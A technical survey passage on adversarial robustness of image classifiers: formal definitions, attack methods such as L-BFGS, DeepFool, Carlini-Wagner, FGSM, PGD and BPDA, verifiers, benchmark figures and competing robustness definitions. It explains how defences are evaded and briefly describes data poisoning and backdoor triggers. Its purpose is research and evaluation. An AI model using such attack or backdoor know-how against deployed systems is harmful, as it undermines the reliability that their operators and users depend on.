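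In the example network, a white-box adversary reads the slopes 1 and 3 off the weights and calculates the answer directly, as above. A score-based adversary can estimate the slopes with three queries. The margins at (1, 0.5), (0.99, 0.5) and (1, 0.49) are 1, 0.99 and 0.97, so lowering x1 by 0.01 reduces the margin by 0.01, and lowering x2 by the same amount reduces it by 0.03. The same method takes 785 queries on an image of 784 pixels, one for the original and one for each pixel.

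A decision-based adversary would get the answer "A" to all three of those queries and learn almost nothing, so it helps to find the boundary first. The answer is B at (1, 0), A at (1, 0.25) and B at (1, 0.125), so the prediction changes somewhere between the last two points. Halving the gap repeatedly leads to (1, 0.167), at a distance of about 0.33. Lowering both inputs by only 0.25 would also reach the boundary, but the adversary has to try other directions to discover this.

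An attacker's level of access to the network does not affect whether an adversarial input exists. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) makes this point explicitly. Its definitions concern whether a nearby input with some property exists, even if nobody could find it in a reasonable time. A proof of robustness therefore holds against attackers with any level of access. However, the robustness property may be stricter than an application needs, because a network can fail it through inputs that no realistic black-box adversary would find.

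### A changed prediction or a wrong one

The third constraint hides a choice. Suppose the network's answer at x* differs from its answer at x. That is a mistake only if the correct answer has stayed the same. Diochnos and colleagues write c(x) for the correct class of x, and distinguish three conditions that papers had used under the same names:

| Condition | x* is adversarial if | What a checker has to know |
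|---|---|---|
| Prediction change | f(x*) ≠ f(x) | Only the network |
| Corrupted instance | f(x*) ≠ c(x) | The correct class of the reference input |
| Error region | f(x*) ≠ c(x*) | The correct class of every nearby input |

All three conditions coincide if the network classifies x correctly and every input within the allowed distance has the same correct class. Both assumptions are often reasonable for photographs with invisible changes. They can fail, however, and then some inputs meet one condition but not another, while other inputs do the reverse.

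For instance, suppose that the correct class in the example network is A exactly when x2 is at least 0.3. The reference input (1, 0.5) is correctly classified. At (0.7, 0.2) the network switches to B, so the first two conditions count this input as adversarial. The error-region condition does not, because B is correct there. Only the error-region condition counts (1, 0.29) as adversarial, since the network still outputs A, with a margin of 0.37, although the correct class is now B. The adversary needs an L-infinity perturbation of 0.25 to change the prediction, but anything above 0.2 is enough to cause an error.

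So we could prove that this network's prediction is constant within a distance of 0.22, but the proof would also show that the network is wrong somewhere in that region. This holds for any network and any radius if the region crosses a true class boundary, because a constant prediction can't be right on both sides.

Diochnos and colleagues found a much larger gap in an experiment with a simple learning problem. The inputs are strings of 100 bits, and the correct answer is "yes" if certain bits are all 1. The learner, a standard algorithm named FIND-S, starts with the hypothesis that all 100 bits must be 1 and drops a bit whenever a "yes" example has a 0 there. If the true rule involves 20 bits, a random string satisfies it about one time in a million, so a training set of 7,232 random strings almost never contains a "yes". The learner then keeps its first hypothesis, which is almost always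 right because the answer is almost always "no".

A typical random string has about 50 zeros. To make the learned hypothesis change its answer to "yes", an adversary has to flip all of them, so the hypothesis looks very robust under the prediction-change measure. To make it wrong, the adversary only has to flip the roughly 10 zeros among the 20 bits that determine the correct answer, which then becomes "yes" while the hypothesis still answers "no". In the experiments, averaged over 500 runs, the prediction-change and corrupted-instance measures were both about half the size of the hypothesis, and the error-region measure was about half the size of the true rule. A classifier whose answer is hard to change scores well on the first two measures, but it is easy to make wrong because its answer stays the same when the correct one changes.

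Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Hardness of Robust Classification*, give an example of the opposite kind, where a perfect classifier looks as fragile as possible. They compare the error-region condition, which they call "exact in the ball", with the corrupted-instance condition, "constant in the ball". In their example, the correct answer is the parity of certain bits, meaning whether the number of ones among them is odd or even. Flipping any one of those bits changes both the correct answer and a perfect classifier's answer. The classifier therefore fails the constant-in-the-ball condition at every input, although it never fails the exact-in-the-ball condition.

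The comparison is worse under the constant-in-the-ball condition in *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023). In the parity problem, a classifier that always gives the same answer fails on only half of all inputs, so it scores better under this measure than a perfect classifier. Parity is an extreme case, but the paper also gives a familiar example: a few strokes can turn a handwritten 3 into an 8, whereas photographs of boats and dogs are well separated.

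These examples favour the error-region condition, and Diochnos and colleagues recommend it as the default. However, applying it requires knowing the correct class of inputs that nobody has labelled. In a theoretical study c is a known formula, but nobody has such a formula for images. *Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) likewise treats accuracy across a neighbourhood as measurable only where correct labels are available throughout it. Liu (2026), in *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms*, restates all three conditions as smallest-perturbation problems but leaves the error-region version out of the later analysis, partly because correct classes are rarely available outside the training set.

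The two formulations differ in what they could express if those classes were available. In Seshia and colleagues' formula, the adversary's target T(x) depends only on the reference input, so the formula can express the first two conditions but not the third. Dreossi and colleagues' constraint A(x, x*, β) depends on both inputs, so it can include c(x*).

A practical check for real networks has to use one of the first two conditions, so choosing a radius means assuming that the correct class does not change within it. This assumption causes little trouble if the radius is small enough that no allowed x* truly belongs to another class. Otherwise, a correct network will fail the check, and any network that passes must misclassify some input. No verifier can detect this problem by analysing the network, because it depends on the true classes of the inputs.

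### What falls outside the definition

The three constraints describe which inputs count as successful attacks, but not what the adversary knows or how many queries it can make. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, puts attackers' goals, capabilities and knowledge under separate headings in its taxonomy of attacks, which seems cleaner.

Dreossi and colleagues discuss the adversary's access separately, but it also enters their third constraint when they consider adversaries who train a substitute network and attack that instead. They add the condition that if x* changes the substitute's prediction, it also changes the real network's. This accurately describes what the adversary hopes for, but as a constraint on x* it adds nothing to the simpler requirement that x* change both predictions. Whether x* changes the real network's prediction doesn't depend on how the adversary found it.

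An adversary who wants a varied collection of failures, as in some work on rendered scenes, also fits the definition poorly. Dreossi and colleagues have this adversary *maximise* α, which now measures the distance between one failure and another. But their optimisation version only provides for minimising α, and the distance in their definition is measured from the reference input.

Some attacks have no distance limit. *NatADiff* (2025) describes attacks that alter the meaningful content of an image without changing the class that a person would see in it. The formal definition can cover these attacks by making the distance constraint always true, but then X̃ has to be something like "images that people would still call a dog", which nobody can specify formally. A norm ball is a crude but useful substitute for that set, because a program can check whether an input is inside it.

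Data poisoning is a more fundamental omission, and Dreossi and colleagues explicitly leave it out of scope. The definition takes the network f as given, while a poisoner changes the training data and so changes f. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) formulates poisoning as a bilevel problem, meaning one optimisation inside another. In simplified form, the attacker chooses a set P of poisoned examples to

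minimise L_adv(θ*) subject to θ* = the weights that training produces from the clean data and P,

where L_adv is low when the trained network does what the attacker wants on a set of target examples. Limits on the number of poisoned examples and on the size of each change take the place of the distance constraint.

One could force poisoning into the three-constraint form by treating the whole training set as the input x and the training program as f. But evaluating f once would then mean training a network from scratch, and a verifier would have to reason about every possible training run. Proving that the finished network resists small perturbations doesn't rule out poisoning either. A common aim of poisoning is a backdoor, where the network behaves normally until a trigger, such as a small white patch, appears in the input. A patch that turns black pixels white has an L-infinity size of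 1, so a proof for all perturbations up to 0.1 does not cover it. *From Approximation to Emergence* also notes that training a network to resist small perturbations need not reveal a backdoor in its training set.

Finally, the definition concerns one reference input at a time, which Dreossi and colleagues acknowledge by calling the property local. On the example network, the smallest L-infinity perturbation that reaches a tie is 0.25 from (1, 0.5), but it is 0.05 from (0.8, 0.3) and 0.625 from (1, 1). The figure for one input is a poor guide to the figure for another, so anyone who wants a single figure for the network has to choose between the worst case, the average and the share of inputs above some threshold.

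## How the main attacks and verifiers fit that formulation

For a network with two inputs, a few lines of algebra gave both the smallest successful perturbation and the most damaging one of a given size. An image classifier has thousands of inputs and its loss is not convex, so a search can end far from the best answer. Each attack below therefore solves an easier problem instead. In the formulas, r = x* − x is the perturbation, y is the correct class, y′ is a target class the adversary picks, and L(x, y) is the loss at x for class y.

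### Looking for the smallest perturbation

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, looked for the closest image that the network assigns to a chosen class:

minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = y′ and x + r ∈ [0, 1]ⁿ

The box [0, 1]ⁿ is the admissible set, ‖r‖₂ ≤ α is the distance constraint, f(x*) = y′ is the target behaviour, and the adversary minimises α. The target behaviour is the hard part, because a class label jumps from one value to another and gives an optimiser no slope to follow. Szegedy and colleagues replaced it with a loss:

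minimise c·‖r‖₂ + L(x + r, y′) subject to x + r ∈ [0, 1]ⁿ

They solved this with a version of L-BFGS that keeps every pixel within the box. L-BFGS is a standard algorithm that estimates curvature from recent gradients. The constant c sets how strongly distance is penalized. In the earlier example network, score A = 2·relu(x1 + x2), score B = relu(x1 − x2) + 1.5, the reference input is (1, 0.5) and the target is B. With c = 2, the solution has length 0.14 and the network still predicts A. The length is 0.35 with c = 1.5 and 0.47 with c = 1.2, and the network predicts B in both cases. The best c is just below 1.58, where the length approaches the true minimum of 0.316.

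The attack therefore also has to search over c. Because c multiplies the distance, the closest adversarial input comes from the largest c that succeeds, although Szegedy and colleagues describe the search as finding the minimum. The method would be exact if the loss were convex, but for neural networks it is an approximation. It is still far more effective than random noise. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 made handwritten digits hardly readable, but 51% were still classified correctly. Optimised perturbations with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to 0%.

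Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, dropped the target class and the limits on pixel values. Their adversary minimises ‖r‖₂ subject only to f(x*) ≠ f(x). DeepFool treats the network as if it were linear. For a linear margin m(x) with slopes w, the nearest tie is at

r = −m(x)·w / ‖w‖₂²

DeepFool takes this step, recomputes the slopes at the new point, and repeats until the class changes. With several classes, each step goes to the nearest linearised boundary. On the example network, m = 1, w = (1, 3) and ‖w‖₂² = 10, so one step of (−0.1, −0.3) reaches the exact answer, (0.9, 0.2). The classes tie at that point, so DeepFool lengthens the total perturbation by 2% to cross the boundary.

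The step is exact because no ReLU switches on or off along the way. At (0.8, 0.9) the slopes are (2, 2), and DeepFool moves from there to a tie at (0.325, 0.425), a distance of 0.672. A closer tie exists at (0.6, 0.3), a distance of 0.632, but it lies where x1 is larger than x2 and the slopes are different. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues acknowledge that DeepFool doesn't guarantee the smallest perturbation. In their experiments it still found slightly smaller perturbations than L-BFGS, and much faster. On one network for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images in ten classes, DeepFool took 1.1 seconds per image and L-BFGS took more than 50.

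Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, went back to the problem with a target class and a box, and chose better replacements for both. Their L2 attack solves

minimise ‖r‖₂² + c·g(x + r),

where g is the highest score of any class other than y′, minus the score of y′. Once y′ leads by κ, g stays at −κ, so the attack gains nothing from making the network even more confident. On the example network with κ = 0, every c of at least 0.2 gives the exact length of 0.316, whereas with the cross-entropy loss the length kept changing with c. On a real network a large c makes gradient descent rush off in a poor direction, so Carlini and Wagner search for a small c that works.

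They compared seven versions of g on 1,000 test cases. With randomly chosen target classes, attacks using the margin between raw scores succeeded every time. Attacks using the margin between softmax probabilities succeeded in only 44% to 74% of cases, depending on how they enforced the box. Softmax never changes which class scores highest, so the two versions express the same constraint, but the raw-score version has much more useful gradients.

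To enforce the box constraint, Carlini and Wagner write x* = ½(tanh(w) + 1) and optimise over w. Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, every w gives an image inside the box. Not all of these images are admissible, because stored images have only 256 brightness levels, so the attack rounds the result and, if the rounded image no longer fools the classifier, adjusts one pixel at a time. Rounding matters for very small perturbations, such as one that fooled a classifier of large photographs by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel.

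### Looking for the most damaging perturbation

The fast gradient sign method fixes the distance and maximises the loss. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced the loss by its linear approximation at x. Under the constraint ‖r‖∞ ≤ ε, each pixel then contributes separately, and the best choice is to move every pixel by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss:

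x* = x + ε·sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

*Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes clipping pixels to their valid range, which keeps x* admissible. The target behaviour is L(x*, y) ≥ β, and the adversary wants the largest β.

On the example network, the slopes of the margin at (1, 0.5) are (1, 3). Class A has a probability of 0.73, so the loss falls by about 0.27 per unit of margin, and its gradient is about (−0.27, −0.81), with signs (−1, −1). With ε = 0.3 the attack moves the input to (0.7, 0.2), which the network classifies as B, but with ε = 0.2 it reaches only (0.8, 0.3), which is still classified as A. Taking signs ignores that x2 matters three times as much as x1. This is correct under L-infinity because each input has its own limit. One step is enough on this network because both slopes of the margin are positive throughout the unit square. Goodfellow and colleagues note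 that the method is also exact for logistic regression, but on deep networks it is a rough approximation.

They used the same reasoning to explain why adversarial inputs exist. Suppose a linear score depends on 784 pixels, each with a weight of size w. Moving every pixel by ε in the worst direction changes the score by 784εw, while choosing each pixel's direction at random typically changes it by only about √784 εw = 28εw. Many tiny changes can therefore add up to a large one without any complicated nonlinearity.

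Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

x_{k+1} = Π(x_k + s·sign(∇ₓL(x_k, y)))

Here s is the step size, and Π moves the result to the nearest allowed input. For L-infinity, Π clips each pixel to within ε of its original value and to the valid range. With ε = 0.3 and s = 0.1, the attack on the example network visits (0.9, 0.4), (0.8, 0.3) and (0.7, 0.2). A fourth step would reach (0.6, 0.1), but Π moves it back to (0.7, 0.2). The constraints are the same as for the gradient sign method. The extra steps help on networks whose gradient changes direction along the way.

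Madry and colleagues (2017), as Dreossi and colleagues summarise their work, built this attack into training:

minimise over θ the average of [ max over r ∈ S of L(θ, x + r, y) ]

S is the set of allowed perturbations, θ is the network's weights, and the average is over the data. In practice, PGD approximates the inner maximum, and training then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the inputs PGD finds. Goodfellow and colleagues had earlier trained on a mix of ordinary examples and one-step attacks. This cut a digit classifier's error on gradient-sign inputs from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random changes of ±ε left the error at 86.2%, so the perturbations used in training have to be adversarial.

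Adversarial training doesn't by itself prove that a network satisfies a property, because PGD may miss the worst perturbation, in which case training minimises an underestimate of the worst-case loss. Madry and colleagues conjectured that PGD finds the strongest inputs available to any adversary who relies on gradients. Even if true, the conjecture wouldn't cover adversaries who use other methods.

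Expectation over transformations is for attacks that must survive a change of viewpoint or lighting. Dreossi and colleagues recast the 2018 version by Athalye and colleagues, whose adversary wants one input that works across a distribution of transformations t, such as rotations and translations. The admissible set is still the box. The other two constraints become averages over t:

E[d(t(x*), t(x))] ≤ ε and E[log P(y′ | t(x*))] ≥ β

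The adversary maximises β. Trying every transformation is usually impossible, so the attack samples transformations at each step and follows the average gradient.

Suppose that a sensor shifts both inputs of the example network by −0.05, 0 or +0.05, with equal probability. The network assigns class B to the input (0.74, 0.24) without a shift, but a shift of +0.05 adds 0.2 to the margin of A and restores class A. The input (0.69, 0.19) gets class B under all three shifts, but it requires a perturbation of 0.31 instead of 0.26. A high average doesn't guarantee success under every transformation, so this property is weaker than "x* is adversarial for all t".

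### Attacks without access to the gradient

A black-box adversary faces the same constraints but needs another way to search. It can query the real network on many inputs, train a substitute network on the answers, attack the substitute with any of the methods above, and submit the result to the real network. This works only if adversarial inputs transfer between networks. Szegedy and colleagues tested transfer among six digit classifiers. Images made to fool one classifier gave another an error rate from 2% to 87%. The highest rate was between two linear classifiers that differed only in the strength of their weight penalty.

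The other way is to estimate the gradient from small changes in the scores, as in the three-query example in the previous section. An adversary with a good estimate can run any of the gradient methods, but this takes many more queries.

### Verifiers and the claim that no such input exists

A verifier starts from the same three constraints and tries to prove that no x* meets them all. Reluplex, which Katz and colleagues published in 2017, treats the network itself as further constraints. For the example network with an L-infinity limit of 0.2, the query is to find numbers such that

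0.8 ≤ x1 ≤ 1 and 0.3 ≤ x2 ≤ 0.7

h1 = relu(x1 + x2) and h2 = relu(x1 − x2)

2·h1 ≤ h2 + 1.5

Every constraint in this query is linear except the two ReLUs. Reluplex extends the simplex method, the classic algorithm for linear constraints, to handle ReLUs. The query has no solution, which proves that A wins throughout the region. With a limit of 0.3, the query has solutions, including (0.7, 0.2).

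Other verifiers replace the network with a simpler approximation that allows every output the network can produce, and possibly more. If the approximation contains no violation, neither does the network, but a violation in the approximation may be spurious. In the terminology of *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Meng, Bai and colleagues, 2022), such a verifier is sound but not complete, meaning that everything it proves is true but it can't prove every true property. It can therefore make a network look less robust than it is, whereas an attack that misses adversarial inputs makes the network look more robust than it is.

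### The comparison table

Dreossi and colleagues put these methods into one table. The version below uses uniform notation, corrects a few entries and adds what each method looks for.

| Method | Admissible x* | Distance | Target behaviour | Result sought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-BFGS | [0, 1]ⁿ | ‖r‖₂ ≤ α | f(x*) = y′ | Smallest α |
| Carlini–Wagner | [0, 1]ⁿ | ‖r‖ ≤ α, in a chosen norm | f(x*) = y′ | Smallest α |
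| DeepFool | Any vector | ‖r‖₂ ≤ α | f(x*) ≠ f(x) | Smallest α |
| Gradient sign, PGD | Valid pixel range | ‖r‖∞ ≤ ε | L(x*, y) ≥ β | Largest β |
| Expectation over transformations | [0, 1]ⁿ | E[d(t(x*), t(x))] ≤ ε | E[log-probability of y′ at t(x*)] ≥ β | Largest β |
| Substitute models | Valid pixel range | ‖r‖₂ ≤ α | f(x*) ≠ f(x) | Any x*, found on the substitute |
| DeepXplore | Valid pixel range | Permitted changes, such as brightness | Networks disagree; neuron coverage ≥ β | Varied errors |
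| Rendered scenes | Images of possible scenes | Distance between failures | The whole system violates its requirement | Varied failures |
| Reluplex and other verifiers | The network's input domain | x* ∈ S_in(x) | f(x*) ∉ S_out(f(x)) | Proof that no x* exists |

S_in(x) is a permitted region around x, and S_out(f(x)) is the set of acceptable outputs.

Some of the original entries fit poorly. In their worked example for Madry and colleagues, Dreossi and colleagues write the target behaviour as

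max over r ∈ S of L(θ, x + r, y) ≥ β

This condition doesn't mention x*, so either every candidate meets it or none does. On the example network with a limit of 0.3, the maximum loss is 0.80, so the condition holds for β = 0.75 and even the unchanged reference input, with a loss of 0.31, would count as adversarial. Their table has the correct version, L(θ, x*, y) ≥ β. The outer minimisation over θ doesn't belong in the definition, because the definition takes the network as fixed.

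Model extraction fits the formulation less well. The attacker copies a network by querying it and succeeds if the copy agrees with the original on many inputs, so there is no reference input and no x* to find. Dreossi and colleagues list extraction next to substitute-model attacks, presumably because a stolen copy makes a good substitute. In that case, extraction is a step taken before the search for x* rather than an instance of the search.

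The table also lists the gradient sign method as targeted, while the text describes it as untargeted. Both versions exist, since an adversary can lower the loss for y′ instead of raising it for y. Another entry in the targeted group appears to cite defensive distillation, which is a defence. The intended citation was probably an attack by some of the same researchers.

### Why a failed attack is weak evidence

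A change to a network can make a gradient attack fail without making the network more robust. If we multiply both scores of the example network by 1,000, every prediction and every distance to the boundary stays the same. But the margin at (1, 0.5) becomes 1,000, and the probability of B becomes about e^(−1000), which a computer stores as zero. The computed gradient of the loss is then also zero, so the gradient sign method leaves the input unchanged and finds no adversarial input. An attack on the raw scores still finds one immediately.

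Defensive distillation probably benefited from much the same effect. It trains a second network to imitate the probabilities that a first network outputs, and divides the scores by a constant during training. In early tests, it reduced the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner's attacks later succeeded on 100% of the images they tried.

In 2018 Athalye, Carlini and Wagner coined the term "obfuscated gradients" for the general problem, in which a defence makes the gradient useless without removing the adversarial inputs. For example, if the network first rounds each input to the nearest 0.1, tiny changes to (1, 0.5) have no effect and the gradient is zero, although (0.7, 0.2) still gets class B. Their attack method, backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), replaces such a step with a smooth approximation when computing gradients. If the attacker treats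 the rounding as leaving its input unchanged, the gradient signs are again (−1, −1) and the attack works.

A defence should therefore be tested against several different attacks. AutoAttack is a standard set of four, which *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) lists as two variants of PGD with automatic step sizes (APGD), the targeted FAB attack and the Square attack. FAB looks for a minimal perturbation, and Square uses random search without gradients. If Square succeeds where the gradient attacks fail, the gradients are suspect. AutoAttack needs no tuning for each defence, which makes results comparable, but a fixed set of attacks can miss weaknesses peculiar to one defence. *RobustBench* therefore invites submissions of attacks adapted to individual models.

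*MeanSparse* (2024) shows how much measured robustness can depend on the attack. The method adds an operation to an already trained network that suppresses small variations in its internal features. Its largest CIFAR-10 model scored 78.21% against PGD with 50 steps. RobustBench's leaderboard lists the model at 75.28% against AutoAttack and 73.10% against an adapted attack using BPDA. The network without the added operation scores 73.71%, so the operation appeared to add 1.6 points under AutoAttack but lost 0.6 under the adapted attack. Other entries fell further. One model dropped from 71.28% to 64.20% when the evaluation also included inputs that APGD had produced against the older model it was based on. Another dropped from 18.50% to 7.40% under two of AutoAttack's methods, APGD and 30 restarts of Square.

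### Robust accuracy today

These percentages are robust accuracies, the share of test images that the network classifies correctly both unaltered and under every attack in the evaluation. As of April 2026, the best robust accuracy on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard was 73.71%, for L-infinity perturbations of up to 8/255, or about 3% of the brightness range. The same model classifies 93.68% of unaltered images correctly, so perturbations this small cause it to misclassify about a fifth of all test images that it otherwise gets right. The model that Madry and colleagues trained scores 44.04%, and an ordinary undefended network scores 0%. On CIFAR-100, the best robust accuracy under the same limit was 42.66%.

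The leading CIFAR-10 model dates from 2024. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, found no newer model among the leaderboard's 98 entries, which may mean that progress has slowed or that fewer people submit their models. The robust models in Bunzel's CIFAR-10 comparison were on average 7.6 points less accurate on unaltered images than ordinary networks of the same or a similar architecture.

Accuracy measured under attack is only an upper limit on true robust accuracy, because a better attack can lower the measured figure. Certified accuracy, the share of images for which a verifier proves robustness (*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, 2026), is a lower limit. RobustBench reports 32.64% under attack and 32.24% proved for one small network. That leaves 0.4% of the test images undecided, but the network classifies only 44.73% of unaltered images correctly. The leaderboard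 gives no proved figure for the leading model, so its true robust accuracy could be well below the 73.71% measured under attack.

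## Definitions of robustness around one input and over a population

Robust accuracy counts the images on which the correct class keeps the highest score under attack. This is only one way to define stability around an input. *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property* (Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2021) identified four definitions behind common training methods and compared them by logic and then by experiment.

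### Four definitions around one input

Let x be a reference input, y its correct class and x* any input within distance ε of x. All four definitions put a condition on every such x*. The last column of the table applies them to the example network from the earlier sections, which has scores A = 2·relu(x1 + x2) and B = relu(x1 − x2) + 1.5. The reference input is (1, 0.5), the norm is L-infinity and ε is 0.2.

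| Definition | Condition on every x* | Example network |
|---|---|---|
| Classification robustness | Class y has the highest score | Holds |
| Strong classification robustness | Class y has a probability above η | Holds for η = 0.52, fails for η = 0.6 |
| Standard robustness | ‖f(x*) − f(x)‖ ≤ δ | Holds for δ = 0.8, fails for δ = 0.5 |
| Lipschitz robustness | ‖f(x*) − f(x)‖ ≤ L·‖x* − x‖ | Holds for L = 4, fails for any smaller L |

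In this region x1 is larger than x2, so a perturbation (r1, r2) changes score A by 2·(r1 + r2) and score B by r1 − r2. With both inputs limited to changes of 0.2, score A changes by at most 0.8 and score B by at most 0.4. Score A changes by 0.8 at (0.8, 0.3), where the probability of A is also at its lowest, 0.55. Along the line from (1, 0.5) to that corner, score A changes by four times the size of the perturbation, and no direction gives a larger ratio.

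Casadio and colleagues derive classification robustness from data augmentation, which adds altered copies of an image to the training set under the same label. The strong version exists because the condition "has the highest score" provides no gradient for training, so earlier work on training from logical constraints used a probability threshold of 0.52 instead. Casadio and colleagues associate standard robustness with adversarial training, and Lipschitz robustness with methods that limit how quickly a network's output can change as its input changes.

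The first two definitions refer to the correct class, and the other two to the network's own output at x. A network that assigns the same wrong class to x and all nearby inputs therefore fails classification robustness but may well satisfy standard robustness. Casadio and colleagues prefer to compare with the network's own output in every definition, to keep robustness separate from accuracy. *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* (Wurm, 2024) defines a version of classification robustness that does this, requiring the predicted class to stay the same but allowing it to be any class.

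### Which definitions imply which

Lipschitz robustness with constant L implies standard robustness with δ = εL, because L·‖x* − x‖ is at most εL for every x* within ε of x. On the example network, this gives δ = 0.2 × 4 = 0.8, the value in the table.

The converse fails. Take a network with one input and the output

g(x) = relu(kx) − relu(kx − 1),

which rises from 0 to 1 between x = 0 and x = 1/k and then stays at 1. Around x = 0 the output never moves by more than 1, so standard robustness holds with δ = 1 for every ε. Lipschitz robustness needs L to be at least k once ε reaches 1/k, and k can be as large as we like. Casadio and colleagues go further and claim that some models with standard robustness are not Lipschitz robust for any L. That is true of functions in general but not of ReLU networks. As Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) note in *Lipschitz Thinking*, every feedforward network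 made of standard layers, apart from attention layers, has some finite Lipschitz constant.

Lipschitz robustness at x is also weaker than it sounds, because it compares other inputs only with x, not with each other. Wurm's counterexample is the function that returns its input when the input is rational and 0 otherwise. This function satisfies the definition at 0 with L = 1 but is discontinuous everywhere else.

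Strong classification robustness implies classification robustness when η exceeds 0.5. The probabilities add up to 1, so if class y has more than half, no other class can have as much. The implication fails with η = 0.4. If the correct class has probability 0.45 and another class has 0.50, the correct class meets the threshold but the prediction is wrong. The converse fails on the example network, where A has the highest probability throughout the region but its probability drops below 0.6.

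No implication links the two classification definitions to the other two. Two cases on the example network are enough to show this:

- At (1, 0.5) with ε = 0.2, both classification definitions hold for η = 0.52. Standard robustness fails for δ = 0.5, so Lipschitz robustness must fail for L = 2.5.
- At (0.8, 0.3) with ε = 0.1, Lipschitz robustness holds for L = 4 and standard robustness for δ = 0.4. Both classification definitions fail for any η above 0.5, because (0.7, 0.2) gets class B.

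Casadio and colleagues illustrate the disagreement with an ambiguous handwritten digit that a network classifies as a 7 with 51% confidence. If a small perturbation raises this confidence to 91%, classification robustness holds although the confidence has changed a lot. If the perturbation lowers it to 49% and the network predicts 9 instead, classification robustness fails although the confidence has barely changed. They regard both results as mistakes. That seems right for a system that acts on the confidence, for example by braking only above 90%. For a system that acts only on the class, the first change is harmless and the second matters.

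The margin, which is the gap between the highest score and the next highest, connects the two groups. If no score moves by more than δ, the highest score falls by at most δ and any other score rises by at most δ. Standard robustness therefore guarantees that the class stays the same wherever the margin exceeds 2δ.

The scale of the scores also matters. Dividing both of the example network's scores by 100 changes no predictions, so classification robustness is unaffected, but standard robustness then holds for δ = 0.008. A value of δ or L for raw scores therefore means little unless we know the size of the margins.

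The same verifier can check both kinds of property. For the L-infinity norm, Wurm turns standard robustness into a classification problem by extending the network to output every difference f(x*)ᵢ − f(x)ᵢ, every negated difference, and the constant δ. If we treat these outputs as class scores, δ is the highest score at every x* exactly when no original score moves by more than δ.

### Proof, attack and random sampling

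For any of the four definitions, Casadio and colleagues distinguish three measurements over a dataset:

- *Constraint satisfaction* is the share of reference inputs around which the property holds for every x*. Measuring it takes a verifier.
- *Constraint security* is the share around which an attack finds no violation. They use projected gradient descent (PGD).
- *Constraint accuracy* is the share of randomly drawn x* that meet the condition, averaged over the reference inputs.

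Satisfaction, security and constraint accuracy can differ widely. Consider classification robustness on the example network, with (1, 0.5) as the only reference input and ε = 0.3. Satisfaction is 0% because (0.7, 0.2) gets class B, and security is 0% because PGD reaches that point. But constraint accuracy is about 96.3%, because the inputs with class B form a triangle that covers only 3.7% of the allowed region within the unit square.

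Random sampling makes a network with more inputs look even more robust, because random changes to many pixels largely cancel out. In the earlier example of a linear score with 784 equally weighted pixels, suppose that the margin is an eighth of the most that an adversary could remove. The adversary can then change the class using only an eighth of the allowed distance, but fewer than one in 100 million uniformly random samples changes it.

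Casadio and colleagues saw this effect in their own networks. Random sampling gave 100% for standard robustness and more than 98% for strong classification robustness, and they dropped the measurement as "deceivingly high". Security and accuracy do not bound each other, but neither can be lower than satisfaction, because a property that holds everywhere also holds at any point an attack or a sampler tries.

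### Training for one definition and verifying another

The experiment used two greyscale image sets with ten classes each. Fashion-MNIST has 28 × 28 pictures of clothing, and the reduced version of GTSRB has 48 × 48 pictures of German traffic signs. The main networks had a single hidden ReLU layer, with 100 neurons in the attack experiments. Casadio and colleagues cut the layer to 30 neurons for the verifier, Marabou, and replaced softmax, which Marabou could not handle, with raw scores clamped between −100 and 100.

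For each dataset, they trained a baseline network on cross-entropy alone. They trained three more with an extra penalty for violating one property on inputs that PGD found. The property was strong classification robustness for one network, standard robustness for another and Lipschitz robustness for the third. The settings were ε = 0.1 under L-infinity, η = 0.52, δ = 10 and L = 10. Marabou then checked three of the properties around each of 200 test images. The table gives the percentage of images for which each property held.

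| Dataset and training | Classification | Standard | Lipschitz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, baseline | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Fashion-MNIST, strong classification | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Fashion-MNIST, standard | 2.0 | 65.8 | 0 |
| Fashion-MNIST, Lipschitz | 34.0 | 100 | 0 |
| GTSRB, baseline | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GTSRB, strong classification | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| GTSRB, standard | 3.0 | 24.0 | 0 |
| GTSRB, Lipschitz | 4.5 | 97.0 | 0 |

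Casadio and colleagues conclude that training for a stronger property helps a network satisfy a weaker one, since Lipschitz training did better on standard robustness than training for standard robustness did. The gain is large on both datasets, but the parameters account for some of it. With ε = 0.1, a Lipschitz constant of 10 limits the change in the output to 1, a tenth of what the standard property allowed. Training a network for standard robustness with δ = 1 would have separated the effect of the definition from the effect of the tighter limit.

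The same arithmetic explains how a network can satisfy standard robustness on every image but Lipschitz robustness on none. A change of 5 in its scores over a distance of 0.1 is within the standard limit of 10 but well above the Lipschitz limit of 1 at that distance. The zeros in the last column may not all represent counterexamples, because Casadio and colleagues also describe Lipschitz robustness as not yet feasible for solvers such as Marabou. At least one query may have gone unanswered elsewhere in the table too, since 65.8% is not a whole number of images out of 200 but would fit 131 out of 199.

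They also report that training for strong classification robustness improved classification robustness, but only by one image in 200 on each dataset, which could easily be chance. The clamped scores may partly explain the weak effect. A threshold of 0.52 guarantees the top class only if the outputs are probabilities, since with raw scores another class can score 50.

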